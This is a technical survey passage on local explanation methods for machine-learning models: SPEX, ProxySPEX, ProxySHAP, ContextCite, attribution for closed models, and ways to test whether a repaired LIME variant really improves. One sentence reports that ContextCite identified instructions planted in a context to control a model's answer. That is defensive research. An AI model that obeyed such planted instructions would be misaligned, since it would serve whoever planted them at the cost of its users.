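SPEX does this with three different batches. In the paper's largest setting, a text of 93 to 215 words takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries, and a text of 974 to 1,992 words takes 43,008. A setting with batches of 16 masks takes a sixteenth as many. For 14 features or fewer, querying every mask gives all the interactions exactly and takes at most 16,384 queries, fewer than the paper's budget of 21,504 for 14 features.

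The table compares R² at the largest setting, with the same number of queries for every method. The third column shows the best of the methods that list every group.

| Input | LIME | Listing every group | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 256–511 words | 0.43 | – | 0.48 |
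| Questions about several articles, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

For the reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX kept only about 100 terms on average. But it doesn't always outscore a fit with all the pairs, which scored 0.59 to SPEX's 0.57 for questions about 32 to 63 sentences.

These scores come from random masks that leave out about half the input, so a method can score well and still fit poorly close to the full text. They also put KernelSHAP at a disadvantage, because it gives more weight to nearly full and nearly empty texts. Its R² was as low as −17 on the longest reviews.

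Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate wrong answers. They altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, and GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92 per cent of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version. For a small Llama model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, a remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 per cent, which is more direct evidence than the scores that the sentence contributed to the errors.

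### ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number about tenfold by also assuming that a large group of features rarely matters unless smaller groups within it do too. They checked this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, removing one feature at a time from each of the strongest groups. Over 80 per cent of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest. They ran this check on surrogates that SPEX had already fitted well, so it is weaker evidence about models that SPEX can't fit.

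ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. It queries the model on uniformly random masks.
2. It fits boosted trees to the outputs. These are a long series of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before.
3. It calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the full set.
4. It refits those coefficients to the original outputs if cross-validation shows that this helps.

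The tests used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) queries for n features, or 1,300 to 5,300 queries for 100 features. ProxySPEX's R² was roughly 15 to 25 per cent higher than that of a Lasso without interactions, and it kept improving with more queries after the Lasso had stopped. The saving in time, about threefold for a small text classifier and fivefold for a larger model that matches images with captions, was smaller than the saving in queries.

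Boosted trees are greedy, so, like a single tree, they can miss the effect of a group of features when its smaller subsets have no effect. ProxySPEX's trees did badly in a simulation where ten random groups of five features had effects and no smaller groups did. Also, 200 coefficients are too many to show a user, so the designer still has to pick a few.

Interactions may be unnecessary if the aim is only to find the few most important features. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five attention heads (small components inside a language model) that mattered most for maths problems. A method without interactions did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500. However, 500 is few for ProxySPEX, which used 5,000 in its original experiments on attention heads.

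A newer method corrects the trees' mistakes. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use the fact that

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the trees' errors

Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the first part exactly and estimates the second from the same queries. Across 54 datasets, it generally had a lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ (an extension of KernelSHAP to groups), often by a factor of ten or more.

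The correction can do more harm than good. For groups of up to k features (k ≥ 2), the bound on its variance grows with n^(k−1) divided by the number of queries, where n is the number of features. For triples among 100 features, the correction would therefore need far more than 10,000 queries to be useful. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. They also used ProxySHAP to explain how CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, combined 60 to 72 words and image patches. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower there without improving the result.

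### Words, sentences or documents

A language model's prompt can contain thousands of words, and scoring each one takes many queries. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations of three text classifiers depend on the sample size. They used between 1,000 and 7,000 altered texts and compared each explanation with the one from LIME's default 5,000. The average similarity was 84 and 82 per cent on two of the datasets, but only 71.5 per cent on film reviews. Similarity was lower for longer texts and, on the film reviews, especially sensitive to small changes in sample size below about 4,000. The explanation from 5,000 texts is noisy too, so these figures don't measure the distance from LIME's target quantity.

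Using whole sentences as features leaves far fewer scores to estimate. It also removes many interactions between features, because words that interact, such as "never" and "fails", are usually in the same sentence and so are kept or removed together. But the explanation can't show which word in a sentence mattered. To find out, a designer can start with documents or paragraphs, then split only the highest-scoring ones into sentences and words. The same approach works for other units, such as the messages in a conversation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the steps of a model's written reasoning as units and tests how much disturbing earlier steps lowers the probability of later ones.

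### Turning an answer into a number

LIME explains a numerical output, but a language model returns text. The usual solution is to measure how likely the model is to give its original answer when part of the prompt is missing. The method appends that answer to each altered prompt, runs the model once on the combined text, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

This also works with random decoding. The model may give a different answer each time, but the probability of a fixed answer doesn't vary, so the randomness affects only which answer gets explained. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares explanation methods this way on six models, using answers from both greedy and random decoding.

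One drawback of using the original answer's probability is that it depends on wording as well as meaning. If deleting a sentence changes the model's preferred answer from "Paris" to "It is Paris", the probability of the original answer falls although the content hasn't changed. Kang and colleagues mention comparing the texts themselves instead, for example by the similarity of their embeddings. This requires generating a new answer for every mask, which takes longer and brings back the noise from random decoding. For a fixed number of queries, generating one answer for each of many masks is better than generating several for each of a few, because the regression already averages out the decoding noise, and new masks also reduce the error from the surrogate's imperfect fit.

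### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME to find which parts of the supplied text led a model to make a statement. Their method works as follows:

1. It splits the supplied text into sentences.
2. It draws random masks that keep each sentence with probability 1/2, and deletes the rest.
3. For each mask, it calculates the probability p of the original statement and converts it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
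4. It fits a Lasso to the log-odds, with equal weights. The coefficients are the scores.

Using log-odds instead of log-probability matters most for short, confident answers. If deleting a sentence lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5, the log-probability falls by only 0.7 but the log-odds fall by 4.6. For long answers, p is tiny, so the two measures are almost the same.

In one example, ContextCite explained an answer about the weather in Antarctica using only 32 masks, although the context had 98 sentences. So few masks were enough because only two of the sentences mattered. An irrelevant sentence could be mistaken for one of them only if it was present in nearly the same masks, and the chance of an exact match over 32 masks is about one in four billion. The effect of deleting both sentences was also close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

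A linear surrogate fits less well when two sentences repeat the same fact, or when the answer combines facts from both. In this invented example, the log-odds of an answer are −2 without the necessary information and 4 with it:

| | Linear scores | Effect of deleting each one alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | −6 |
| The answer needs both | 3 and 3 | −6 and −6 | +6 |

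Leaving aside the Lasso's penalty, ContextCite gives two sentences the same scores whether they repeat the same fact or are both needed for the answer. Deleting one sentence at a time separates these cases but gives neither copy of a repeated fact any credit. The sign of the interaction between the sentences also distinguishes the cases. LIME's R² of 0.38 to 0.53 on questions about several articles suggests that such cases are common there, since those questions require combining facts.

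Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two models and three datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each. They measured how far deleting the top-scoring sentences lowered the answer's probability, and how well the scores ranked the effects of random deletions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still lists these two measures as the existing ways to check such scores. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including gradients and deleting one sentence at a time. The model's attention weights performed nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. When the text contained instructions planted to control the answer, ContextCite ranked them first more than 95 per cent of the time.

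A high score means that a sentence made the model more likely to generate the statement. The sentence may not support the statement, because the model may have misread it. If the model learned the answer during training, all the scores may be close to zero, which is the correct result.

For a long answer, ContextCite can score the sources for each statement separately, given the part of the answer before it. One pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, so the same masks can be used for every statement. But if an early statement already contains a fact, the model can copy it from there, and the source will get little credit for the later statement. Conversations have a similar problem. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a statement back to earlier messages, then traces those messages back to the ones before them. Adding this to ContextCite improved every measure for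 every model tested. But each ContextCite call took 64 passes over the conversation, while a method based on attention needed one.

### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Many commercial models don't return the probability of a chosen answer, and repeated queries to them are expensive. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes perturbation methods as prohibitively expensive for generated text. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) uses an open model to calculate the probability of the closed model's answer, so all the altered prompts go to the open model.

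The evidence on whether this works depends on what the scores are meant to match. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the effects of deleting text from yes-or-no questions across pairs of models. The models agreed less on these effects than on their predictions. Agreement on the effects was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. In contrast, *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) found that a stand-in model could identify the sources of an AI agent's action well even when it seldom chose that action. Some stand-ins did so better than the acting model.

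The second result offers limited reassurance, because the test compared the scores with sources that annotators had marked. *RoPE-LIME* was likewise tested against sentences that people had labelled as supporting the answer. A good stand-in can find the evidence that should matter, but the closed model may have relied on something else. To check, a designer can delete the few sentences the stand-in scores highest and query the closed model again to see whether its answer changes.

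### Leave-one-out scores from gradients

With access to the model's internals, a designer can estimate the effect of deleting each source without actually deleting the sources one by one. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) replaces deletion with a setting from 0 to 1 that gradually reduces the attention the model pays to a source. One gradient then shows how the answer's log-probability begins to change as attention to each source is reduced. Because the change may speed up or level off before the source is gone, the method also estimates higher derivatives along random directions. It calculates the effect directly for the few sources where these estimates are least certain.

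This takes a number of evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε to get every score within ε, however many sources there are. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the higher derivatives to shrink quickly. For ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 215, before an unknown constant, so the method is unlikely to save evaluations with fewer than a few hundred sources. Liaw and colleagues tested it on only one prompt with 12 passages, where they say that deleting each passage in turn may be faster.

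### Checking a shortlist for interactions

A designer who explains a language model's answer can often find the important interactions without SPEX or ProxySPEX. After ContextCite ranks the sentences, the designer queries the model with all 32 combinations of keeping or removing the top five, leaving the rest of the text in place. This measures every interaction among those five exactly, including whether two sentences repeat each other or the answer needs both.

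The shortlist will usually include pairs of sentences that matter only together, because each sentence in the earlier example scored 3 even when the answer needed both. It can miss sentences whose effects cancel out, such as one that raises the answer's probability when another is present and lowers it by the same amount when the other is missing. If ContextCite's surrogate has a low R² on fresh masks and the 32 combinations show no large interactions, a case like this may be the cause, and it is worth trying ProxySPEX on the whole text. ProxySPEX may still miss the pair if neither sentence has any effect on average, so testing every pair is safer when there are few enough sentences.

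## Testing whether a repaired method is better

Papers that repair LIME usually report a number that improved, such as R² or the agreement between runs. Such a number can improve without the explanations getting any better. For example, GLIME's runs agreed most closely at a kernel width where it removed hardly any image segments. A designer can get a fairer picture by comparing the repair with the original LIME in four steps, starting with the cheapest:

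1. Run both methods on simple models for which the designer already knows the right scores.
2. Measure how closely each surrogate matches the target model on fresh inputs, both near the instance and farther away.
3. Measure how much the scores vary between runs when both methods make the same number of queries.
4. Test whether people do a task better with the explanation than without it.

If a method fails on a simple linear model, there is little point in recruiting people for the last step.

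### Models with known answers

The right scores depend on the target quantity, so the designer has to choose that before the test.

These test models cover many of the common faults:

| Test model | Right scores | Likely causes of a wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The coefficients, or each coefficient × (value − reference) | Bins that cancel, or too strong a penalty |
| One decision tree of depth 3 | Shapley values or replacement effects, calculated from every mask | Too wide a neighbourhood, or a surrogate of the wrong form |
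| Any model, plus columns it never reads | 0 for the unread columns | Noise if the scores scatter around 0, built-in error if their average is not 0 |

A tree of depth 3 splits on at most seven columns, so computing exact Shapley values with a fixed reference takes at most 128 queries. One of the columns the tree doesn't use should be a near copy of one it does, because realistic samplers can result in undeserved credit for the copy.

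When the right scores are known, the designer can measure noise and built-in error together as mean squared error, which is a score's variance between runs plus the square of the gap between its average and the right score. Suppose one method's scores have the right average and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its mean squared error is 0.0025. Another method's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.01, but their average is off by 0.10. Its mean squared error is 0.0101, about four times as large, even though its scores vary much less between runs.

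The explanation being tested and the known answer must also describe the same model output. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) checked LIME and SHAP against logistic regression and naive Bayes models, and explained the log-odds instead of the probability. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds but not in the probability. Where the probability is 0.9, a small change in a feature moves the probability by only 0.09 times as much as the log-odds.

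*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tested several methods on models that add up separate effects, some of them interactions between features. Every method's errors grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the interactions. SHAP had the smallest errors, often by several orders of magnitude. LIME appeared to improve as the number of features rose, but only because it failed to explain many of the models, and the larger ones it did explain were simpler. A fair comparison must count these failures or use only the models that every method could explain.

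Some tests take the correct explanation from the data instead of the model. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generated 5,000 rows with 20 features and used a linear rule on five of the features to assign each row to one of three classes. The other 15 features were noise. It then trained a neural network on these rows and judged explanations of the network by the rule's coefficients. The network was right on 92.1 per cent of test rows, so it had not learned the rule exactly. If it relied slightly on a noise feature, a method that correctly reported this would score worse. The test used only rows that the network classified correctly, which reduces the problem, but a network can choose the right class even when it relies partly on noise.

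*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this by using hand-built neural networks whose behaviour is known in advance. It does so because the data alone can't show which features a trained model uses, since many models can fit the same data equally well while using different features (the Rashomon effect).

Passing these tests is weak evidence that a method works on a large network, but failing them is much stronger evidence against it, because a method that explains a three-level tree incorrectly is unlikely to do better on a forest of 500 trees.

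### Fidelity near the instance and farther away

A single R² for the whole neighbourhood mostly reflects where the test inputs fall. An overall score can hide a lot, as Burger showed with the two-feature network, where logistic surrogates gave twice as much disagreement near the instance as overall. The table therefore groups the 4,500 fresh inputs for each of the 50 instances by distance from the instance.

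| Distance from the instance | Share of test inputs | Mean squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall disagreement is the average of the disagreements in the three regions, weighted by each region's share of the inputs. Because only 4.3 per cent of the inputs fell close to the instance, doubling the disagreement there would raise the overall figure from 0.054 to 0.058. At the instances, the surrogate's probability differed from the model's by 0.19 on average.

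Target-Model Skill compares the surrogate with a simpler prediction:

TMS = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

D is the mean squared disagreement with the target model f on a stated set of inputs, g is the surrogate, and r is a reference predictor that the designer chooses. As with R², a perfect match scores 1, and a surrogate no better than the reference scores 0. Burger's reference was a constant, the network's average output over the inputs used to fit the surrogate. Near the instance, the surrogate was therefore only modestly better than a prediction that ignored the features.

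R² has the same form, but its reference is the target model's average output on the test inputs. No other constant fits those inputs better, so R² is never higher than Burger's score.

To test whether a repair helps, a designer can use the original LIME's surrogate as the reference and score the repair by the share of LIME's squared disagreement it removes. In Burger's census test, replacing LIME's sampler with nearby real records cut this disagreement from 0.0172 to 0.0064, a score of 0.63. Both surrogates must be tested on the same inputs, which they were not in the tests of CALIME and ABLE.

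With more features, random sampling almost never produces inputs in the inner region. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, about one input in 23 falls within 0.3 of the instance when there are two features, but fewer than one in 600 million when there are ten. The designer should therefore set the distances deliberately. For a table with ten columns on a common scale, they could draw 200 random directions and test each at distances of 0.3, 1 and 3. For an image with 20 segments, the equivalent is to remove one, five or ten segments at a time. The 600 queries for the table, plus one for the instance itself, can be reused for every method in the comparison.

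The result should be averaged over many instances that were chosen before seeing any explanations. Comparing two figures for the same instance removes much of the variation between instances. Burger found that disagreement near the instance exceeded overall disagreement by 0.056 on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.042 to 0.069.

A surrogate can have good fidelity at every distance and still have questionable scores, because two surrogates can fit about equally well but rank the features differently. When Burger shuffled the columns of the sampled records, the top feature often changed, while the disagreement between surrogate and model hardly did. Measuring fidelity therefore can't replace checking the scores against known answers.

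### Stability with equal queries

A method that always returns the same scores is perfectly stable, so stability is useful mainly for choosing between methods that have already passed the first two steps.

DLIME is an example of how little a perfect score can mean. It fits its surrogate to a cluster of training records without any random choices. The table gives averages over the eight datasets on which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared LIME variants. Regularity is the similarity between the explanations of neighbouring instances.

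| Method | Stability between runs | R² | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLIME | 1.000 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GLIME | 0.994 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| BayLIME | 0.937 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Neural decision tree | 0.955 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

DLIME had the lowest average R² and the lowest average regularity of the methods compared. Its regularity may be low because two similar instances can fall into different clusters, in which case their explanations would be based on entirely different records.

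The table also shows that cosine similarity is an insensitive measure. LIME already has a similarity of 0.994, which leaves almost no room for a repair to improve it. Yet two runs with feature scores of (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2) have a similarity of 0.995, even though the second feature's score has doubled. The standard deviation of each feature's score between runs would show this change.

Both methods should make the same total number of queries to the target model, including any made before the final fit, as in OptiLIME's search for a kernel width and ABLE's adversarial attacks. S-LIME's published gains came from a comparison in which it could make up to 100 times as many queries as LIME. Repeating the test at several sizes, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000 queries, is better because a method with a prior or a strong penalty can look very stable at the smallest size but lose its advantage at the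 largest.

Another kind of test retrains the target model and checks whether the explanation stays the same. This can penalise a correct method. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and one trained model relies on the first while another, equally accurate, relies on the second. The correct ranking then differs between the two models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved a general version of this, and the Lean proof checker has verified the proof. When equally good models can rely on correlated features differently, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair of features in order. Reporting the two features as tied avoids the conflict, but the ranking is then no longer complete.

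### What deletion tests measure

Many papers replace the first two steps with a deletion test, like the one for scanned documents. The test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how the model's confidence changes. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes the usual score, which is the area under this confidence curve. A smaller area is better. A variant removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, for which a larger area is better.

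The result of this test depends on the order of the features but not on the size of their scores. In the earlier spam filter example, deleting "prize" first lowers the spam probability from 0.90 to 0.30 and then to 0.18, which gives an area of 0.42. Deleting "free" first lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60 and then to 0.18, which gives a worse area of 0.57. LIME's scores of 0.54 for "prize" and 0.24 for "free" put "prize" first and get the better result, but scores of 100 and 1 would do equally well.

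Han and colleagues found that a deletion test favours methods that replace features in the same way as the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that Value Zeroing, which scores a feature by the effect of zeroing it, should in theory set the upper limit in a test that measures the change in probability. The paper instead counts changes in the predicted class, which may weaken this advantage.

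But the upper limit holds only for the first deletion. Suppose a filter's output is 0.10, plus 0.80 if either of two words is present, plus 0.05 if a third word is present. Deleting one word at a time gives the first two words scores of zero and the third a score of 0.05, so the third is deleted first in the test. The output is then 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10 in turn, for an area of 0.78. Shapley values rank the first two words highest, which gives outputs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.15 and 0.10, for an area of 0.54. So a method that measures the effect of each single deletion exactly can still score worse on the test when features overlap.

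The fill used for removed pixels can determine which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ran deletion tests on a ResNet50 image classifier with different fills. Depending on the fill, the best method was plain gradients, occlusion, RISE, gradients multiplied by the input, or integrated gradients. Insertion tests gave steadier rankings across 11 fills and 14,000 explanations, but the paper argues that they are still unreliable because the partly filled images don't look like real ones.

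The model's confidence may also fall because the altered image looks strange. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that removing pixels at random at first lowered the model's output faster than removing the pixels that explanations marked as important. Removing random pixels disturbs the whole photograph, while removing the marked ones tends to disturb only one patch.

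The shape of the removed area can have the opposite effect, giving a precise explanation a poor score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this shape reveals information to the model and strongly affects the results. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels of a dog and the test greys them out, the model may still recognise the dog from its outline. Their own test, ROAD, reduces this effect. Unlike some other tests, it doesn't require retraining the model on altered images, which reduces computation by up to 99 per cent.

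Deletion tests are still useful when the user wants to know what a deletion would do, such as whether an image classifier would change its answer without a watermark. The designer should then replace the deleted features with values that match the question, and also report the result with replacement values that neither method used to compute its scores. Deleting features in random order, and in order of the effect each has when deleted alone, gives two baselines that help in interpreting the results.

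### Whether people do better

Most user studies are small, and many collect opinions. The study in *GLIME* is typical, with ratings from ten people in each of its two parts.

GLIME had a higher average rating than LIME on seven of the ten images that the model had classified correctly. If the two methods were equally good, GLIME would do at least this well about 17 per cent of the time. GLIME also had a higher average rating on all ten misclassified images, which is hard to explain by chance. But the ratings measure how helpful the explanations felt. Participants did not have to predict the model's behaviour or identify the cause of a mistake, so the study can't show whether they understood the model any better.

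The study of anchors, in which 26 students predicted what a model would do, comes closer to what a designer needs. A test of a repaired method could work like this:

1. Choose a task that real users have, such as predicting whether a loan decision would change if the applicant's income rose.
2. Assign people at random to see no explanation, the original LIME's explanation, or the repaired method's explanation.
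3. Give everyone the same new cases, and check their answers by querying the target model.
4. Compare the share of right answers, and also how often people were confident and wrong.

A fourth group could see scores in random order. If this group does as well as the second and third, any gain over the first group may come from spending more time on each case.

Ten people are too few for such a test. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent correct requires about 350 independent answers per group. At 20 questions each, that would be 18 people per group, but answers from the same person tend to be alike, and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them raises the number to about 35. The anchors study also suggests letting people answer "I don't know", because its largest effect was on when people chose to answer.

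### How researchers compare variants in practice

Published results give a designer little help in choosing a variant. Knab and colleagues found that about half of the LIME techniques in their survey had no available code, which they think is partly why many papers compare their variant only with standard LIME. Papers that include earlier variants often use S-LIME or BayLIME, which have public code. Knab and colleagues also criticise many papers for using only a few of the available measures, which leaves it unclear whether the new method is better overall. User surveys differ in size and in what participants do, from exploring explanations to picking a favourite.

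*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME and compares it only with LIME and one other variant, LEMON. HF-LIME's surrogates had significantly smaller errors across the datasets and classifiers. The paper also calls HF-LIME more stable, but it measures stability as the variation of these errors across datasets and kernel widths. A method could do well on that measure and still return different scores on every run.

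Broader comparisons from 2025 and 2026, such as those in the papers on EAGLE and ABLE, tend to come from people introducing one of the competing methods. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos were also introducing a method when they tested ten earlier variants on the same eight datasets. By their count, three of the ten had never been tested on tabular data, and breast cancer data, the most common choice for the rest, appeared in only four of the original papers, so the published results were hard to compare.

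But their versions of the older methods don't always match the originals. They describe S-LIME as adjusting the kernel width, while the published S-LIME increases the number of queries. They also ran BayLIME without its main feature, an informative prior.

BayLIME's results are also hard to explain. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say it used the same altered inputs and weights as LIME and differed only in how it fitted the linear surrogate. On any set of inputs, least squares gives a linear surrogate the highest possible weighted R², which a Bayesian fit can match but not exceed. Yet BayLIME's R² was 0.74 against LIME's 0.53 on the breast cancer data, and 0.48 against 0.24 on the digits. The two may have differed in some other setting, in which case part of the gap between variants does not come from their main ideas.

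Before relying on a new implementation of an old method, a designer can check that it reproduces at least one result from the original paper. If it doesn't, its score in the comparison is weak evidence about the method.

### Whether repairing local explanations is enough

Some researchers doubt that any repair will make local explanation methods good enough for important decisions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* cites the most prominent objection, from Cynthia Rudin, who called in 2019 for people to stop using these methods because they can be "misleading and often wrong". Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules. These models need no separate surrogate, so there is no sampling noise, kernel width or reference value to get wrong.

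Part of the argument is that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. This point is weaker against local explanations, which only have to match the model near one instance. People usually defend complex models as more accurate, and a designer can test that. If a small tree or a sparse linear model is nearly as accurate on held-out data, the designer has little reason to explain a complex model instead. An outside auditor can't make this comparison, because they have to examine whatever model the bank already uses.

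The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is a more precise argument against one family of methods. It concerns a user who relies on a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the instance, for example that the output rises or falls with income. Sensitivity is the chance that the user recognises the second description when it is true, and specificity is the chance of recognising the first, both for the least favourable model. For any rule the user might apply to the scores,

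specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50 per cent for both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem covers integrated gradients as well as SHAP, and faster Shapley estimates such as Leverage SHAP and OddSHAP have the same problem.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the instance, with some of the reference data outside the neighbourhood. The class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and SHAP scores do identify a linear model's behaviour.

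This is the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP would mislead anyone. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for a simpler class of models, curves of the form axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. They explained each curve at x = 1. When xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1 over the reference data, the SHAP score and the slope have opposite signs 25 to 50 per cent of the time.

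The theorem doesn't cover LIME, SmoothGrad or plain gradients, because their scores don't have to add up to a particular total. LIME's scores can still change when the model's behaviour changes far from the instance, because at the default kernel width for tabular data, distant rows count almost as much as close ones. The version of LIME that sometimes beat SHAP in the paper's experiments drew its inputs from a narrow Gaussian around the instance, much as C-LIME does.

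The best defence of local methods, from the same paper, is that some of them suit particular tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to determine without error whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided the change in the feature is small enough. How small depends on how sharply the model can curve. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* makes this limit explicit. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might label other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable models in general, but informative when the gradients and curvature are low. SHAP scores and anchors are uninformative when decision trees can have any depth, but informative when the trees must be shallow.

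For example, suppose a model with one feature returns 1 at the instance and has a slope of 3 there. If the slope can change by at most 2 per unit, the output must be between 2.25 and 2.75 when the feature is half a unit higher. The paper suggests including this kind of information about the model's smoothness or robustness in the explanation. According to the paper, the lack of such a guarantee is less serious for debugging and exploring data than for legal or safety-critical uses.

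The direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend can come with a guarantee. If the model's output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, n random queries within a distance δ will detect a change of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92 per cent chance of detecting that the model responds to one feature. For ten features that may act together, a chance of over 90 per cent requires about 20,000 queries. The formula requires a known limit L, which a random forest lacks because its output jumps. The designer can still query a forest at every value the user asks about, but can't rule out a jump between the values tested.
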